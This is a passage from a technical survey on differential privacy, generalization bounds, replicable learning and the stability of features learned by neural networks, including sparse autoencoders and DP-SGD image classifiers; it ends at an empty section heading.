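The gap cannot exceed 1 for any learner, so a bound near 1 guarantees almost nothing. Boudou and colleagues note that the older bound is informative only up to about ε = 0.69 (ln 2), and that DP this strong may be impractical. The newer bound never exceeds 1 when δ = 0, but it is hardly more useful for deep learning, where ε is often between 1 and 10. At ε = 1, it would allow a model with a 10% error rate in training to have a 56% error rate on new data.

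When the training loss is low, a ratio gives a better bound. The proof in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* implies that, for δ = 0, the expected loss on new data is at most e^ε times the expected training loss. At ε = 1, an expected training error of 10% means an expected error of at most 27% on new data, and 2% means at most 5.4%. At ε = 8, the bound is useless unless the expected training error is below about 0.03%, because it otherwise exceeds 100%.

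Neither bound improves with more data. At ε = 1, the distance bound is 0.46 whether there are a hundred images or a million, and only a smaller ε can reduce it. A larger dataset helps indirectly, because learning from it can tolerate more noise, which allows a smaller ε.

Both bounds also concern averages over many training runs, and an average can hide large gaps in individual runs. Kulynych and colleagues construct a learner for a yes-or-no task whose models are wrong about half the time on new data. On the training data, half of its runs produce a model that is always right and the other half a model that is always wrong. The average gap is zero, even though the models with perfect training scores are still wrong about half the time on new data. They show that a small total variation distance rules this out once there are enough records. If the distance is at most 0.05 and there are at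 least 800 records, the average absolute gap is at most 0.2. DP with a small ε gives a stronger guarantee, since the probability of a gap larger than about ε falls exponentially as ε²n grows.

### Using the same data repeatedly

The swap argument requires only a small change in the expected loss on z, which uniform stability already provides. DP has an advantage when people use the same data many times and choose each step based on earlier results, which is called adaptive data analysis. Examples include tuning a model's settings against one validation set and revising a contest entry after seeing its score. Gradient descent is also adaptive, since each step starts from weights that earlier steps computed from the same records.

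*Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations* (2022) notes that post-processing does not always preserve uniform stability. In penalized least-squares regression, for example, one record still changes the last digits of the solution, and a later step that reads those digits can behave completely differently depending on that record. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues also point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that a sequence of stable algorithms, each using the outputs of the previous ones, may not be stable as a whole.

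DP still holds under both kinds of use because of its post-processing and composition properties. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), which began this line of work, describes these properties as a calculus for building complex stable algorithms from simpler ones.

An analyst who wants to estimate k population averages, each to within α, needs more data if the questions are adaptive, meaning that each may depend on earlier answers. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, the sample must contain about log(k)/α² records. If the questions are adaptive and the analyst sees exact sample averages, it must contain about k/α² records. Using a fresh part of the data for each question also requires a sample that grows in proportion to k. Adding noise to the answers, as DP does, reduces the requirement for adaptive questions to about √k/α². For 10,000 questions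 and α = 0.1, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the analyst needs roughly 900 records for fixed questions, 1,000,000 for adaptive questions with exact answers, and 10,000 for adaptive questions with noisy answers.

According to *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026), one extra round of adaptive questions is enough to worsen the error bound, changing its dependence from log k to k. Data splitting works best for two rounds and Gaussian noise for many. For algorithms that must also be accurate on the sample itself, *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) proves that the known methods are close to the best possible.

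### The transfer theorem

The improvement from k to √k depends on a transfer theorem, under which private answers that are accurate on the sample are also accurate for the population. In the version from *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*, the answers must satisfy DP with ε = α and δ = αβ, and lie within α of the sample values except with probability αβ. All the answers then lie within a constant multiple of α of the population values, except with probability at most a constant multiple of β.

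Suppose a private mechanism had a probability of more than β of producing a question whose sample average is far from its population average. The proof uses a thought experiment in which about 1/β copies of the mechanism each run on an independent sample. A monitor with access to the true population picks the question with the largest gap between the two averages and reports it with its sample. With that many copies, the monitor would often find a question with a large gap.

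But the monitor only processes private outputs, and each record belongs to only one sample, so the monitor has the same privacy guarantee as a single copy. A many-sample version of the swap argument then shows that the question the monitor reports must have nearly the same average on its sample as in the population. This contradicts the assumption, so bad questions must be rarer than assumed. The many-sample version adds δ once for each copy, which is why the theorem requires such a small δ.

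Jung and colleagues replace the monitor with a simpler idea. After the mechanism answers, they imagine discarding the dataset and drawing another from the posterior distribution, which is the probability of each possible dataset given those answers. The new dataset and the answers have the same joint distribution as the old dataset and the answers, so the answers must be accurate on the new one too. Answers fixed before a dataset is drawn can be reliably accurate on it only if they are close to the posterior average. DP keeps the posterior average close to the population average, because seeing the answers barely changes the probabilities for any one record. Adding the two distances gives the theorem.

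Jung and colleagues' version has explicit constants. If ε = 0.05, δ = 0.0001, and all the answers are within 0.05 of the sample values with probability at least 99.99%, then all the answers are within about 0.12 of the population values with probability at least 97%. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that this field had had little effect on practice, because earlier bounds improved on data splitting only for enormous datasets. Their bounds improve on it for much smaller datasets.

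These results also apply to questions that someone thinks of after training. Suppose a researcher searches a privately trained network for an internal variable that seems to respond to dogs. If the researcher has seen only the network and ε is small, the variable's average response on the training images should be close to its average on new ones. The guarantee no longer applies if the researcher then uses the exact responses on the training images to choose another variable.

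### A classifier for coin tosses

Dwork and colleagues showed the danger of reusing holdout data, which analysts normally set aside for a final test. They generated 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by a coin toss. Because the labels were random, no classifier could be right more than 50% of the time on new data.

A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both the training set and the holdout set, by at least one standard deviation in each. From these, the analyst took the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set and combined their votes into a classifier. It appeared to be right over 63% of the time on both sets.

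By chance, about 500 of the 10,000 attributes pass the test. Their average correlation with the holdout labels is about 0.015, which is negligible for a single attribute. Over 500 votes, however, these correlations shift the total by about a third of its standard deviation, enough to raise the apparent accuracy from 50% to 63%. The holdout set failed as a final test because the analyst had already used it to choose the attributes.

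As a remedy, Dwork and colleagues propose an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls the analyst's access to the holdout set. For each quantity the analyst wants to check, it makes a noisy comparison of the averages on the training and holdout sets. If they roughly agree, it returns the training average, which the analyst already knows. Otherwise it returns the holdout average plus noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. The number of checks can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as the number that find a disagreement grows more slowly than the square of that size.

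With Thresholdout, the same analyst no longer overfitted to the holdout set, and the reported accuracy was off by at most about 4 percentage points. In a second simulation, 20 of the attributes were weakly related to the label, and Thresholdout still let the analyst find a good classifier. The best possible classifier for this data is right about 61% of the time, less than the 63% accuracy measured on the ordinary holdout set when the data was pure noise.

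The simulations used less noise than the proof requires, so they show that the method can work at settings the theorem does not cover.

### What carries over from training

The swap argument also works for quantities other than loss, so Kulynych and colleagues extend the result to any property of a model and an example that takes values between 0 and 1. Such properties include accuracy on pictures with added noise, accuracy on adversarial examples, and the change in a prediction when a sensitive attribute changes. Under DP, the expected value of every such property differs between training data and new data by no more than the earlier bound. They call this "What You See Is What You Get".

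For subgroups, they prove a version that does not weaken as the group gets smaller. If the training set contains at least one member of a group, the expected accuracy on that group's training examples differs from the accuracy on new members by no more than the same bound. The bound is weaker for calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. It is ten times as large when predictions are sorted into ten equal ranges of confidence.

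Their experiments with CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, show the effect on blond men, who appear in only 1,387 of about 163,000 training images. One standard remedy, importance sampling, draws images from rare groups more often during training. The table gives accuracy on blond men after 50 passes through the data, with no other measures against overfitting.

| Training method | Training images | Test images |
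|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99% | 42% |
| Ordinary training with importance sampling | 100% | 38% |
| DP-SGD | 41% | 29% |
| DP-SGD with importance sampling | 96% | 85% |

With ordinary training, the network classified nearly every blond man in the training set correctly, so importance sampling had almost no errors to correct. Its errors on blond men appeared only on the test data. With DP-SGD, these errors were visible during training, and correcting them there also largely corrected them on the test data.

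Without importance sampling, DP-SGD made the network worse at classifying blond men than ordinary training did, as is common for rare examples in private training. DP only ensures that a property seen on the training data carries over to new data, whether the property is good or bad.

For ε between 2 and 12 on CelebA, importance sampling also lowered overall test accuracy by about 8 percentage points, while reducing the difference between the best and worst groups by 40 to 60 points. On a dataset of wildlife photographs with some very small groups, overall accuracy fell much more. Drawing the same few images very often also weakens their privacy guarantee.

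In another experiment, Kulynych and colleagues trained networks to resist adversarial examples. With ordinary adversarial training, accuracy on altered images was about 30 points higher for training images than for test images. Adding noise to the gradients reduced this gap to less than 10 points, and a small amount of noise also improved accuracy on altered test images. Stopping training early worked about as well. The noisy training did not clip gradients, so it had no DP guarantee and the theorem does not explain the result.

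The theorem also leaves much of the CelebA result unexplained. At ε = 2 it allows a gap of up to 76 points, and at higher ε an even larger one, but the gap for blond men was only 12 points with DP-SGD and 11 with importance sampling added. Kulynych and colleagues found that the gap widened as ε grew, which is consistent with the bound, but strengthening other common measures against overfitting also narrowed it.

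### Bounds closer to what people measure

Research from 2026 has narrowed the gap between theory and measurement. In *From Privacy to Generalization*, Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026) use max-information, a quantity that Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015. Max-information is the logarithm of the largest factor by which seeing the trained model can raise the probability of any training set. The approximate version ignores events with a small total probability.

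For n records and δ = 0, the main term in the 2015 bound on max-information was nε²/2. Lampert and colleagues reduce it to nε²/8. At ε = 1, with a very large dataset and a training error of 10%, the old bound guarantees an error of at most about 57% on new data, and the new one about 31%. Unlike the bounds from the swap argument, this guarantee holds with high probability for a single training run. But the gap it allows between training error and error on new data does not approach zero as the dataset grows. Lampert and colleagues conclude that, at least by their analysis, stronger privacy is a more promising way to guarantee generalization than more data alone.

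DP-SGD has a positive δ, which complicates such proofs, as *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds via a Novel Class of Change of Measure* (2026) also notes. An algorithm with a positive δ can publish each record with probability δ, so it can expose at least one of n records with probability close to nδ when nδ is small. Lampert and colleagues accordingly prove that no finite bound is possible if the permitted probability of failure is below nδ.

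They then calculate bounds for real networks using PAC-Bayes theory. This theory starts from a prior, a distribution over models that normally cannot depend on the training data, and gives a weaker guarantee the further the final models are from it. A bound on max-information lets them learn the prior privately from the same data.

For a network with 1.2 million weights that classifies handwritten digits, DP-SGD gave a training error of 16.4% and a guaranteed error of at most 24.8% on new data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a network with 13.2 million weights had a training error of 78.2% and a guaranteed error of at most 84.8% on new data. The guaranteed gap is small, at less than 7 points, but random guessing gives an error of 90%, so the network had learned little. Lampert and colleagues call such bounds "necessarily conservative and often loose", and warn practitioners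 not to use them as a guide.

Bounds can be much tighter when each record has a limited number of possible values, the case studied by Liu, Shiu and colleagues (2026) in *On the Generalization Error of Differentially Private Algorithms via Typicality*. For 1,000 records with two possible values each and ε = 1, their formulas limit the average gap to about 0.06, compared with 0.46 from the swap argument. An older formula they quote gives nearly the same figure without DP, provided the learner ignores the order of the records and has a discrete set of outputs, so privacy contributes almost nothing to this result. With ten million records and a million possible values, their method improves substantially on earlier bounds only when ε is small.

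Direct measurements disagree on whether private training narrows the gap between training and test performance. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) compared ordinary training with DP-SGD and found similar test errors, but the gap was about half as large with DP-SGD because the private networks fitted their training data less closely. *The Impact of Generalization Techniques* (2024) applied other measures against overfitting to private and non-private image classifiers. These reduced the gap in both, but it remained consistently smaller in the non-private ones. Comparing private training with ordinary training that lacks such measures can therefore make private training look more useful than it is.

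### Sufficient but not necessary

All these guarantees assume that new examples come from the same distribution as the training data. A private network that uses the road as a shortcut for recognizing cars will do about as well on new pictures of cars on roads as it did in training, but the theorems don't cover cars indoors or pictures from a different source.

Models can also generalize well without DP. A survey in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) describes useful bounds for ordinary networks, including an upper bound of 40.9% on the error of an image classifier on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Most of these bounds rely on compression. Few models can be specified by a short description, so it is unlikely that any of them would fit the training data well by luck.

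*Requential Coding* (2026) extends this approach to language models trained on two billion tokens, and its guarantees improve as the models get larger with the amount of data fixed. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) obtains guarantees for language models trained further on tasks with checkable answers, by compressing only the change in their weights. Neither method uses DP.

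Averaging models can also make a learner more stable. *Algorithmic stability via ensembling* (2026) studies learners that combine many models, each trained on a random part of the data. In its examples, such a learner can be far more stable than a bound based on total variation distance implies, and its stability improves with the number of records while that bound stays the same.

Even adaptive use does not strictly require DP. *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization* (Ligett and Shenfeld, 2019) shows that local statistical stability is necessary and sufficient for generalization under adaptive use. As of 2022, according to *Adaptive Data Analysis with Correlated Observations*, this condition had not led to new algorithms, whereas DP has many algorithms available.

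A model can generalize well while depending heavily on a single record. Dwork and colleagues note that a model with a short description is not necessarily differentially private, because differential privacy forbids revealing even a few bits about one individual. For example, a compressed model could generalize well and still reproduce one person's telephone number exactly.

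## Will learners who saw different examples form the same concept?

Two models can both do well on new data and still rely on different concepts, so a small generalization gap does not settle whether learners agree. Impagliazzo, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducibility in Learning*, proposed a much stricter test. Two learners run the same algorithm A on independent samples S₁ and S₂ from one distribution, using the same string r of internal random choices. The algorithm is ρ-replicable if, for every distribution,

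Pr[A(S₁; r) = A(S₂; r)] ≥ 1 − ρ.

Replicability is stricter than DP in two ways. It compares datasets that may have no record in common, while DP compares datasets that differ in one record, and it requires identical outputs rather than just similar output probabilities. It is weaker in that it concerns typical samples from a distribution, whereas DP covers every possible dataset. Replicability is also easier to check, because anyone can run an algorithm twice on fresh samples and compare the results. Impagliazzo and colleagues cite proofs that verifying DP from an algorithm's outputs alone is infeasible.

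### Rounding to a shared grid

Suppose two learners each estimate the bias of the same fair coin from their own 10,000 flips. Each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.005, and the two match exactly only about 0.6% of the time. Rounding both estimates to a fixed grid makes them match more often, but they can still differ when the true bias is near a boundary between cells. If the cells run from 0 to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2 and so on, the estimates almost always land in the same cell for a coin of bias 0.55, but a fair coin's bias is on the boundary at 0.5, so its estimates land in different cells half the time.

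Impagliazzo and colleagues shift the whole grid by a random amount that both learners know. Each learner finds the cell that contains its estimate and reports the midpoint. The learners disagree only if a boundary falls between their estimates, which happens with probability equal to the distance between the estimates divided by the cell width. For the fair coin, the average distance is about 0.0056 and the cells are 0.1 wide, so the learners disagree about 5.6% of the time. The boundaries are equally likely to fall anywhere, so no bias is now more likely than another to lie near one. Reporting the midpoint adds an error of up to 0.05 to the estimated bias.

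Halving the disagreement takes four times as many flips. To bring it down to 1% with the same cells, each learner needs about 320,000 flips. Impagliazzo and colleagues prove that an increase of this kind is unavoidable. Telling a coin of bias 1/2 + τ from one of bias 1/2 − τ takes about 1/τ² flips, and doing so replicably, with a probability of disagreement of at most ρ, takes about 1/(τ²ρ²).

The same method works for other tasks. To list the common items in a population, such as the most frequent words in a language, learners can share a randomly chosen frequency cutoff. An item is then rarely so close to the cutoff that one learner includes it and another leaves it out. For linear classifiers, Impagliazzo and colleagues replace the grid with a randomly shifted tiling of a higher-dimensional space.

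The learners do have to share their random choices. Suppose each makes its own while estimating the bias of a coin. As the bias rises gradually from 0.1 to 0.9, an accurate learner's most likely answer must change at some point. At that point two answers are tied for most likely, so neither has a probability above one half, and two independent learners agree at most half the time. Chase, Moran and Yehudayoff (2023), in *Replicability and stability in learning*, prove that many learning tasks have such a ceiling on agreement when the randomness is not shared. With shared randomness, the probability of agreement can come as close to 1 as desired. *On the Computational Landscape of Replicable Learning* (2024) notes that learners can share randomness in practice by sharing a random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices.

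### From agreement to privacy

The rounded estimate is not private in any useful sense. Changing one of 10,000 flips moves the observed frequency by 0.0001, which carries it across a randomly placed boundary with probability 0.001. If the shift stays secret, the estimate satisfies DP with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001, but δ should be far below 1/n, and this is ten times 1/n. If the learners publish the shift so that others can repeat their work, the output is a deterministic function of the flips and has no useful DP guarantee.

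*Stability is Stable* (Bun, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to convert any replicable algorithm into a private one. For the coin, one could collect 100 separate batches of 10,000 flips and round the estimate from each with the same shift. Nearly all the batches usually give the same answer. Changing one flip changes at most one of the 100 answers, so a private selection procedure can hide the change and still report a common answer. The full method repeats this with several random strings, in case the batches disagree too much under one of them. The number of batches grows in proportion to 1/ε and to the logarithm of 1/δ, so strong privacy requires only a moderate multiple of the original sample.

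### From privacy to agreement

The opposite conversion matters more for shared concepts because it turns insensitivity to one record into agreement between learners who have no records in common. Group privacy alone is too weak to guarantee this agreement, because two fresh samples of m records can differ in all m, and the group privacy bound is then mε.

Bun and colleagues get a better result because the samples are random. The effects of m random records partly cancel, like the steps of a random walk, so their total grows roughly as ε√m. An ε somewhat below 1/√m is therefore enough, with a very small δ. Their proof uses max-information, which also bounds the generalization gap. If the output reveals little about which sample the learner drew, the algorithm's distribution of outputs is nearly the same for almost every sample.

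An algorithm with a larger ε can reach this level by running on a random sample of a larger dataset. If it has ε = 1 on 1,000 records and draws them at random from a million, its ε with respect to the million is about 0.0017. The number of records required grows from n to about n², ignoring constants and logarithms. Bun and colleagues prove that some tasks require this increase. To estimate the biases of 10,000 coins when each record contains one flip of every coin, an unconstrained learner needs on the order of 10 records, a private one 100 and a replicable one 10,000, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

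At this stage the two learners have nearly the same probabilities for each output, but they could still draw different outputs. If both spread their probability evenly over 1,000 outputs and drew independently, they would agree only once in 1,000 times. Correlated sampling makes them agree much more often. Both learners read the same endless random list, in which each entry holds a possible output and a number between 0 and 1. Each learner takes the first entry whose number is below its own probability for that output. Each still draws from its own distribution, but if the total variation distance between the distributions is 0.05, the learners disagree at most 9.5% of the time.

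Sharing a seed in ordinary private training would not make the learners' results identical. If two samples contain 5,010 and 4,980 heads, adding the same noise to both counts leaves them 30 apart. The learners need a rule that gives the same choices for similar distributions.

Correlated sampling also requires a finite set of outputs, and the simple version above reads, on average, as many entries as there are possible outputs. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so nobody could run the conversion on it. Bun and colleagues show that no efficient conversion can work for every task unless public-key encryption can be broken. In their example, the records are encryptions of one secret bit, and the task is to output any encryption of that bit. A private learner can pick a record and scramble it into a fresh encryption of the same bit. An efficient replicable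 learner would output one fixed encryption for 0 and another for 1, so anyone could decrypt a message by checking which one the learner outputs.

Particular tasks may still have their own efficient replicable learners. *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (Noivirt, Sorrell and Tsfadia, 2026) gives the first efficient replicable learner for parity that works on any distribution of inputs. Parity already had an efficient private learner.

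### What the learners must already have in common

These results strengthen the case for single-record insensitivity because a sufficiently private learner with finitely many outputs can, in principle, be converted into one that forms the same concept from entirely separate examples. But the learners must run the same algorithm, draw their examples from the same distribution and use the same random string. A person and a neural network meet none of these conditions. The translation theorem for natural latents allows the agents' models to differ, but the models must make the same predictions.

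The condition that both learners draw from the same distribution may be the easiest to relax. If one learner's coin has a bias of 0.50 and the other's 0.52, they disagree about 20% of the time under the rounding method, compared with 5.6% when the coins match. Bun and colleagues also have a general argument for two distributions that are very close, but its guarantee weakens exponentially as the number of records grows. They list agreement between learners with different distributions as an open problem.

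The random string can also largely determine which concept the learners choose. Bun and colleagues' replicable learner for a finite set of rules draws a random limit on the error, then picks at random a rule whose training error is below that limit. If 50 rules all fit well, the shared string selects one of them, and a different string might select another. The learners agree because they follow a common convention, much as drivers agree on which side of the road to use. Their agreement is therefore no reason to expect a learner outside the group to choose the same rule.

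### Which concepts can a private learner learn?

For some sets of rules, no algorithm can learn privately from every distribution, however many records it has. Whether a set can be learned privately depends on its Littlestone dimension, which is defined by a guessing game. An opponent presents inputs one at a time, the learner guesses each label, and the opponent declares the guess wrong whenever some rule in the set would still fit all the answers so far. The Littlestone dimension is the number of mistakes the opponent can force even the best learner to make.

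Learning theorists call rules of the form "everyone above this height is tall" thresholds. With 1,024 possible cutoffs, the opponent can always ask about the middle of the remaining range. Each mistake halves the range, so the opponent can force ten mistakes. If the cutoff can be any real number, the range can be halved forever, so the dimension is infinite.

*Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (2018) proves that the number of examples a private learner needs grows at least as fast as log* d, where d is the Littlestone dimension and log* counts how many times one must take the logarithm of a number to bring it down to 1. An infinite dimension therefore rules out private learning. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) proves the converse, that every set of yes-or-no rules with a finite dimension has a private learner. Its proof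 relies on a form of agreement called global stability, under which a learner produces the same rule on fresh samples, without any shared randomness, with a probability that may be small but does not vanish. *Ramsey Theorems for Trees and a General 'Private Learning Implies Online Learning'* (2024) extends the negative result to rules with more than two labels.

These results allow a positive δ. With δ = 0, the number of examples must grow at least in proportion to d, and some sets of rules with a dimension of only 2 have no private learner.

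Without a privacy requirement, thresholds are among the easiest concepts to learn. A learner can put the cutoff at the height of the shortest person labelled tall. After 1,000 examples, it misclassifies about 0.1% of new people on average, whatever the distribution of heights. But the cutoff depends entirely on that one person's record, and replacing the record moves the cutoff.

To fix this by rounding the cutoff, the learner must know how coarsely to round. A grid of one centimetre suits ordinary heights but would be useless for a population whose heights all lie within a micrometre of one another. The replicable algorithm that Impagliazzo and colleagues give for a closely related task, finding an approximate median, first has to find how many leading digits typical values share. This is itself a median problem, on a much smaller range. Values of 64 binary digits lead to a problem about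 numbers up to 64, which have about six binary digits, then to one about numbers up to six, and after a few more rounds the problem is trivial. The recursion cannot start if values have unlimited digits. Even with finitely many digits, the bound on the sample size grows quickly, because each round multiplies it by about 3/τ², where τ is the allowed error. That is a factor of about 300 when the answer may lie up to ten percentage points from the true median.

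### Where does "tall" begin?

The impossibility result does not show that private learners cannot have the concept "tall". It applies to a learner that must work at unlimited precision and for every population, including one whose heights all fall within a micrometre. People measure height to about a centimetre and do not mind disagreeing about borderline cases. There are only 201 whole-centimetre cutoffs from 50 to 250 centimetres. According to *Closure Properties for Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020), the number of examples a private learner needs for a finite set of rules grows only with the logarithm of the set's size, and the natural logarithm of 201 is about 5.

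The theory also requires more agreement than a shared concept seems to need. Suppose two learners each see 1,000 different people and place the cutoff at the height of the shortest person labelled tall. Their cutoffs almost never match, and each depends on a single record. Yet the learners disagree about only 0.1% of people on average. By ordinary standards they share a concept of "tall", although their method is neither private nor replicable. Since a replicable learner can always be converted into a private one, no method could give such learners identical cutoffs at unlimited precision for every population.

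The theorem excludes a stable concept whose exact boundary matters at every scale. "Tall" would be such a concept if people cared about the hundredth decimal place. A legal limit, such as a minimum height for a fairground ride, also has an exact boundary, but an authority announces it, so nobody has to infer it from examples.

### Features from repeated runs

Replicability is defined by varying the training data, but experiments on neural networks usually keep the data fixed and change the random seed. Much of this research uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild another network's activations from a few active features at a time, chosen from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can understand, such as "percent signs after numbers".

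Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders from different random seeds on the same data in the same order. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in another and counted it as shared if the two pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In a small language model, Pythia 160M, 42% of about 32,000 features were shared. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, only 30% were. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Features found with many seeds were easier to interpret on average, but some that appeared only once also had clear explanations.

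The instability depends partly on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, smaller dictionaries and an older type of autoencoder. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on the image model DINOv2. Its stability score is the average cosine similarity between matched features from different runs. The middle column shows how much of the variation in the activations each method reproduces.

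| Method | Variation reproduced | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Older sparse autoencoder | 84% | 0.71 |
| TopK sparse autoencoder | 90% | 0.54 |
| Convex matrix factorization | 55% | 0.93 |
| Relaxed archetypal autoencoder | 89% | 0.93 |

The archetypal version requires each feature to lie close to a weighted average of real activations. In practice it builds features from 32,000 cluster centres fixed before training. If every run starts from the same centres, they may act somewhat like the shared grid, and part of the agreement would come from them. Fel and colleagues report that ordinary autoencoders were similarly unstable when 5% or 10% of the data changed. This is closer to a test on different examples, though at least 90% of the data stayed the same.

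A larger study had more favourable results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, though most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features carried most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable ones fired less than half as often, and many responded to fragments of words. Automatically generated descriptions mentioned a substring for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones.

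The 75% is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 30% and 42%, because the models, dictionary sizes and matching rules differ. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, covered much the same region of activation space in every run. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map using different axes, one with north and east and the other with northeast and northwest. Mismatches between individual features may therefore overstate how much the runs differ.

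Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled features from many runs, kept those most likely to recur and built new autoencoders from them. After brief further training, the new autoencoders were more stable than the originals and reproduced the activations about as well. The procedure resembles the vote over batches that turns a replicable learner into a private one, but it doesn't guarantee privacy.

The underlying network stayed the same in all these studies, so unstable features show that the tool can describe one network in several ways, but not whether two networks have different concepts.

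### Do separately trained models converge?

In their 2024 paper on the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation of the world, even when some learn from images and others from text. Such convergence would be strong evidence of shared concepts, because a photograph and a caption have little in common as data.

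Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measurements exaggerate the convergence. One common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the overall pattern of similarities between inputs in two models. With a limited number of inputs, wider networks get higher scores even if their representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to report the best match over all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs, so they are more likely to get a high score by chance.

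To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing between images and captions many times and measured how high the scores rose by chance. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose systematically with size.

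A more local measure counts how many of an input's ten nearest neighbours in one model are also among its ten nearest in the other. The overlap expected by chance is about 1%. This measure's correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 after the correction. As capability increased, the models became more alike in which inputs were neighbours, but not in how far apart the inputs were. For example, two models might both place a photograph of a wolf next to one of a husky but differ in how strongly they separate animals from vehicles.

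Whether models converge thus depends on what counts as a match. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) organize the competing criteria into one framework. They find that the training procedure and objective determine which criteria independently trained models reliably meet.

Similar architecture can also produce agreement. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, and concludes that training drives models apart from a similar starting point. The comparison may be misleading, because CKA can be high even for two random networks if the inputs have a strong pattern of similarity. Either way, a high score between trained models is only weak evidence that they learned the same thing.

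### Agreement between privately trained models

The most direct measurements of agreement between privately trained models are of their predictions. In *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training* (2023), Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues trained thousands of private models on the same data with different random seeds. For medical and financial records they used logistic regression, which has a single best solution without privacy, so all the disagreement came from the privacy noise.

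Models trained with stronger privacy disagreed more. At ε = 2.5, roughly 84% of the models correctly classified the malignant tumour of one 56-year-old patient, so two randomly chosen models gave different answers about 27% of the time. At the stronger privacy setting of ε = 0.5, only 58% were correct and two models differed 49% of the time, almost the 50% expected from random guessing. Disagreement also rose with stronger privacy among image classifiers trained with DP-SGD at ε between about 2 and 7. Their average disagreement was fairly low, but for some images the prediction was no better than a coin toss.

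Lower accuracy does not fully explain this. On artificial data, models within one percentage point of the best possible accuracy could still disagree strongly about some examples. In tests with 500 seeds, *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) also found that accuracy often varied much more between seeds with DP-SGD than with ordinary training.

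These findings are compatible with the equivalence between DP and replicability. DP makes the distribution of possible models nearly the same for neighbouring datasets, but that distribution can be wide, and stronger privacy usually makes it wider. In the theorem, two learners agree because they draw from the distribution with shared randomness, whereas in the experiments each model was drawn separately. More data should narrow the distribution. In penalized regression, for example, the influence of one record is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, so ten times as many records allow a tenth of the noise at the same ε.

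No published study appears to have measured whether two privately trained networks learn the same internal features. The closest evidence comes from *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024), which compared private and non-private models of the same architecture. It used a version of CKA that corrects for similarity among the inputs, and found that the two kinds of model had representations that did not correlate strongly. Private training evidently changed what the networks represented, but this comparison doesn't show whether it would change two private networks in the same way.

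## What does private training do to the features a network learns?

A network that learns from raw pixels has to build its own features, the patterns in an image that its units respond to, such as edges, textures or wheels. DP-SGD clips and adds noise to the gradients that build these features. In an early comparison, features learned this way were worse than hand-designed ones.

### Fixed filters against learned ones

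In *Differentially Private Learning Needs Better Features (or Much More Data)*, Tramèr and Boneh (2020) compared two ways of classifying the small photographs in CIFAR-10. One was a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image. It learned its filters from the pixels with DP-SGD. The other began with a ScatterNet, a fixed cascade of wavelet filters at eight orientations, whose output hardly changes if the image shifts or turns slightly. Only the classifier on top of the ScatterNet learned from the photographs. The wavelet filters don't depend on the training data, so they reveal nothing about it.

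At ε = 3, the best convolutional network trained on pixels classified 59.2% of new images correctly. A linear classifier on the hand-designed ScatterNet features reached 67.0%, and a small convolutional network on the same features reached 69.3%. Even with its worst training settings, the linear classifier reached 59.5%. Without privacy, the linear classifier reaches about 71%, and networks that learn from pixels overtake it. Privacy therefore lowered the linear classifier's accuracy by only about four percentage points.

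The number of weights does not seem to explain why the convolutional network did worse, even though DP-SGD adds noise to each weight. On two simpler image datasets, the linear classifier did better despite having more weights (40,000 against 26,000). On CIFAR-10, shrinking the convolutional network to a similar size made little difference.

Tramèr and Boneh found a better explanation in the speed of learning. Noisy gradients call for small steps, so that the noise averages out, and the best step size with noise was about a tenth of the best without it. At that step size, each network learned at about the same rate with or without noise, but the convolutional network was slow and the ScatterNet classifier was fast. Each step weakens the privacy guarantee, so the number of steps is limited, and a slow network may not learn enough within that limit. On this account, noise does harm mainly by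 ending training before good features have formed.

More data allows more training steps at the same ε. Tramèr and Boneh added as many as 500,000 similar images to the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and found that the convolutional network needed roughly ten times the original data to outperform the hand-designed features.

### Larger networks and borrowed features

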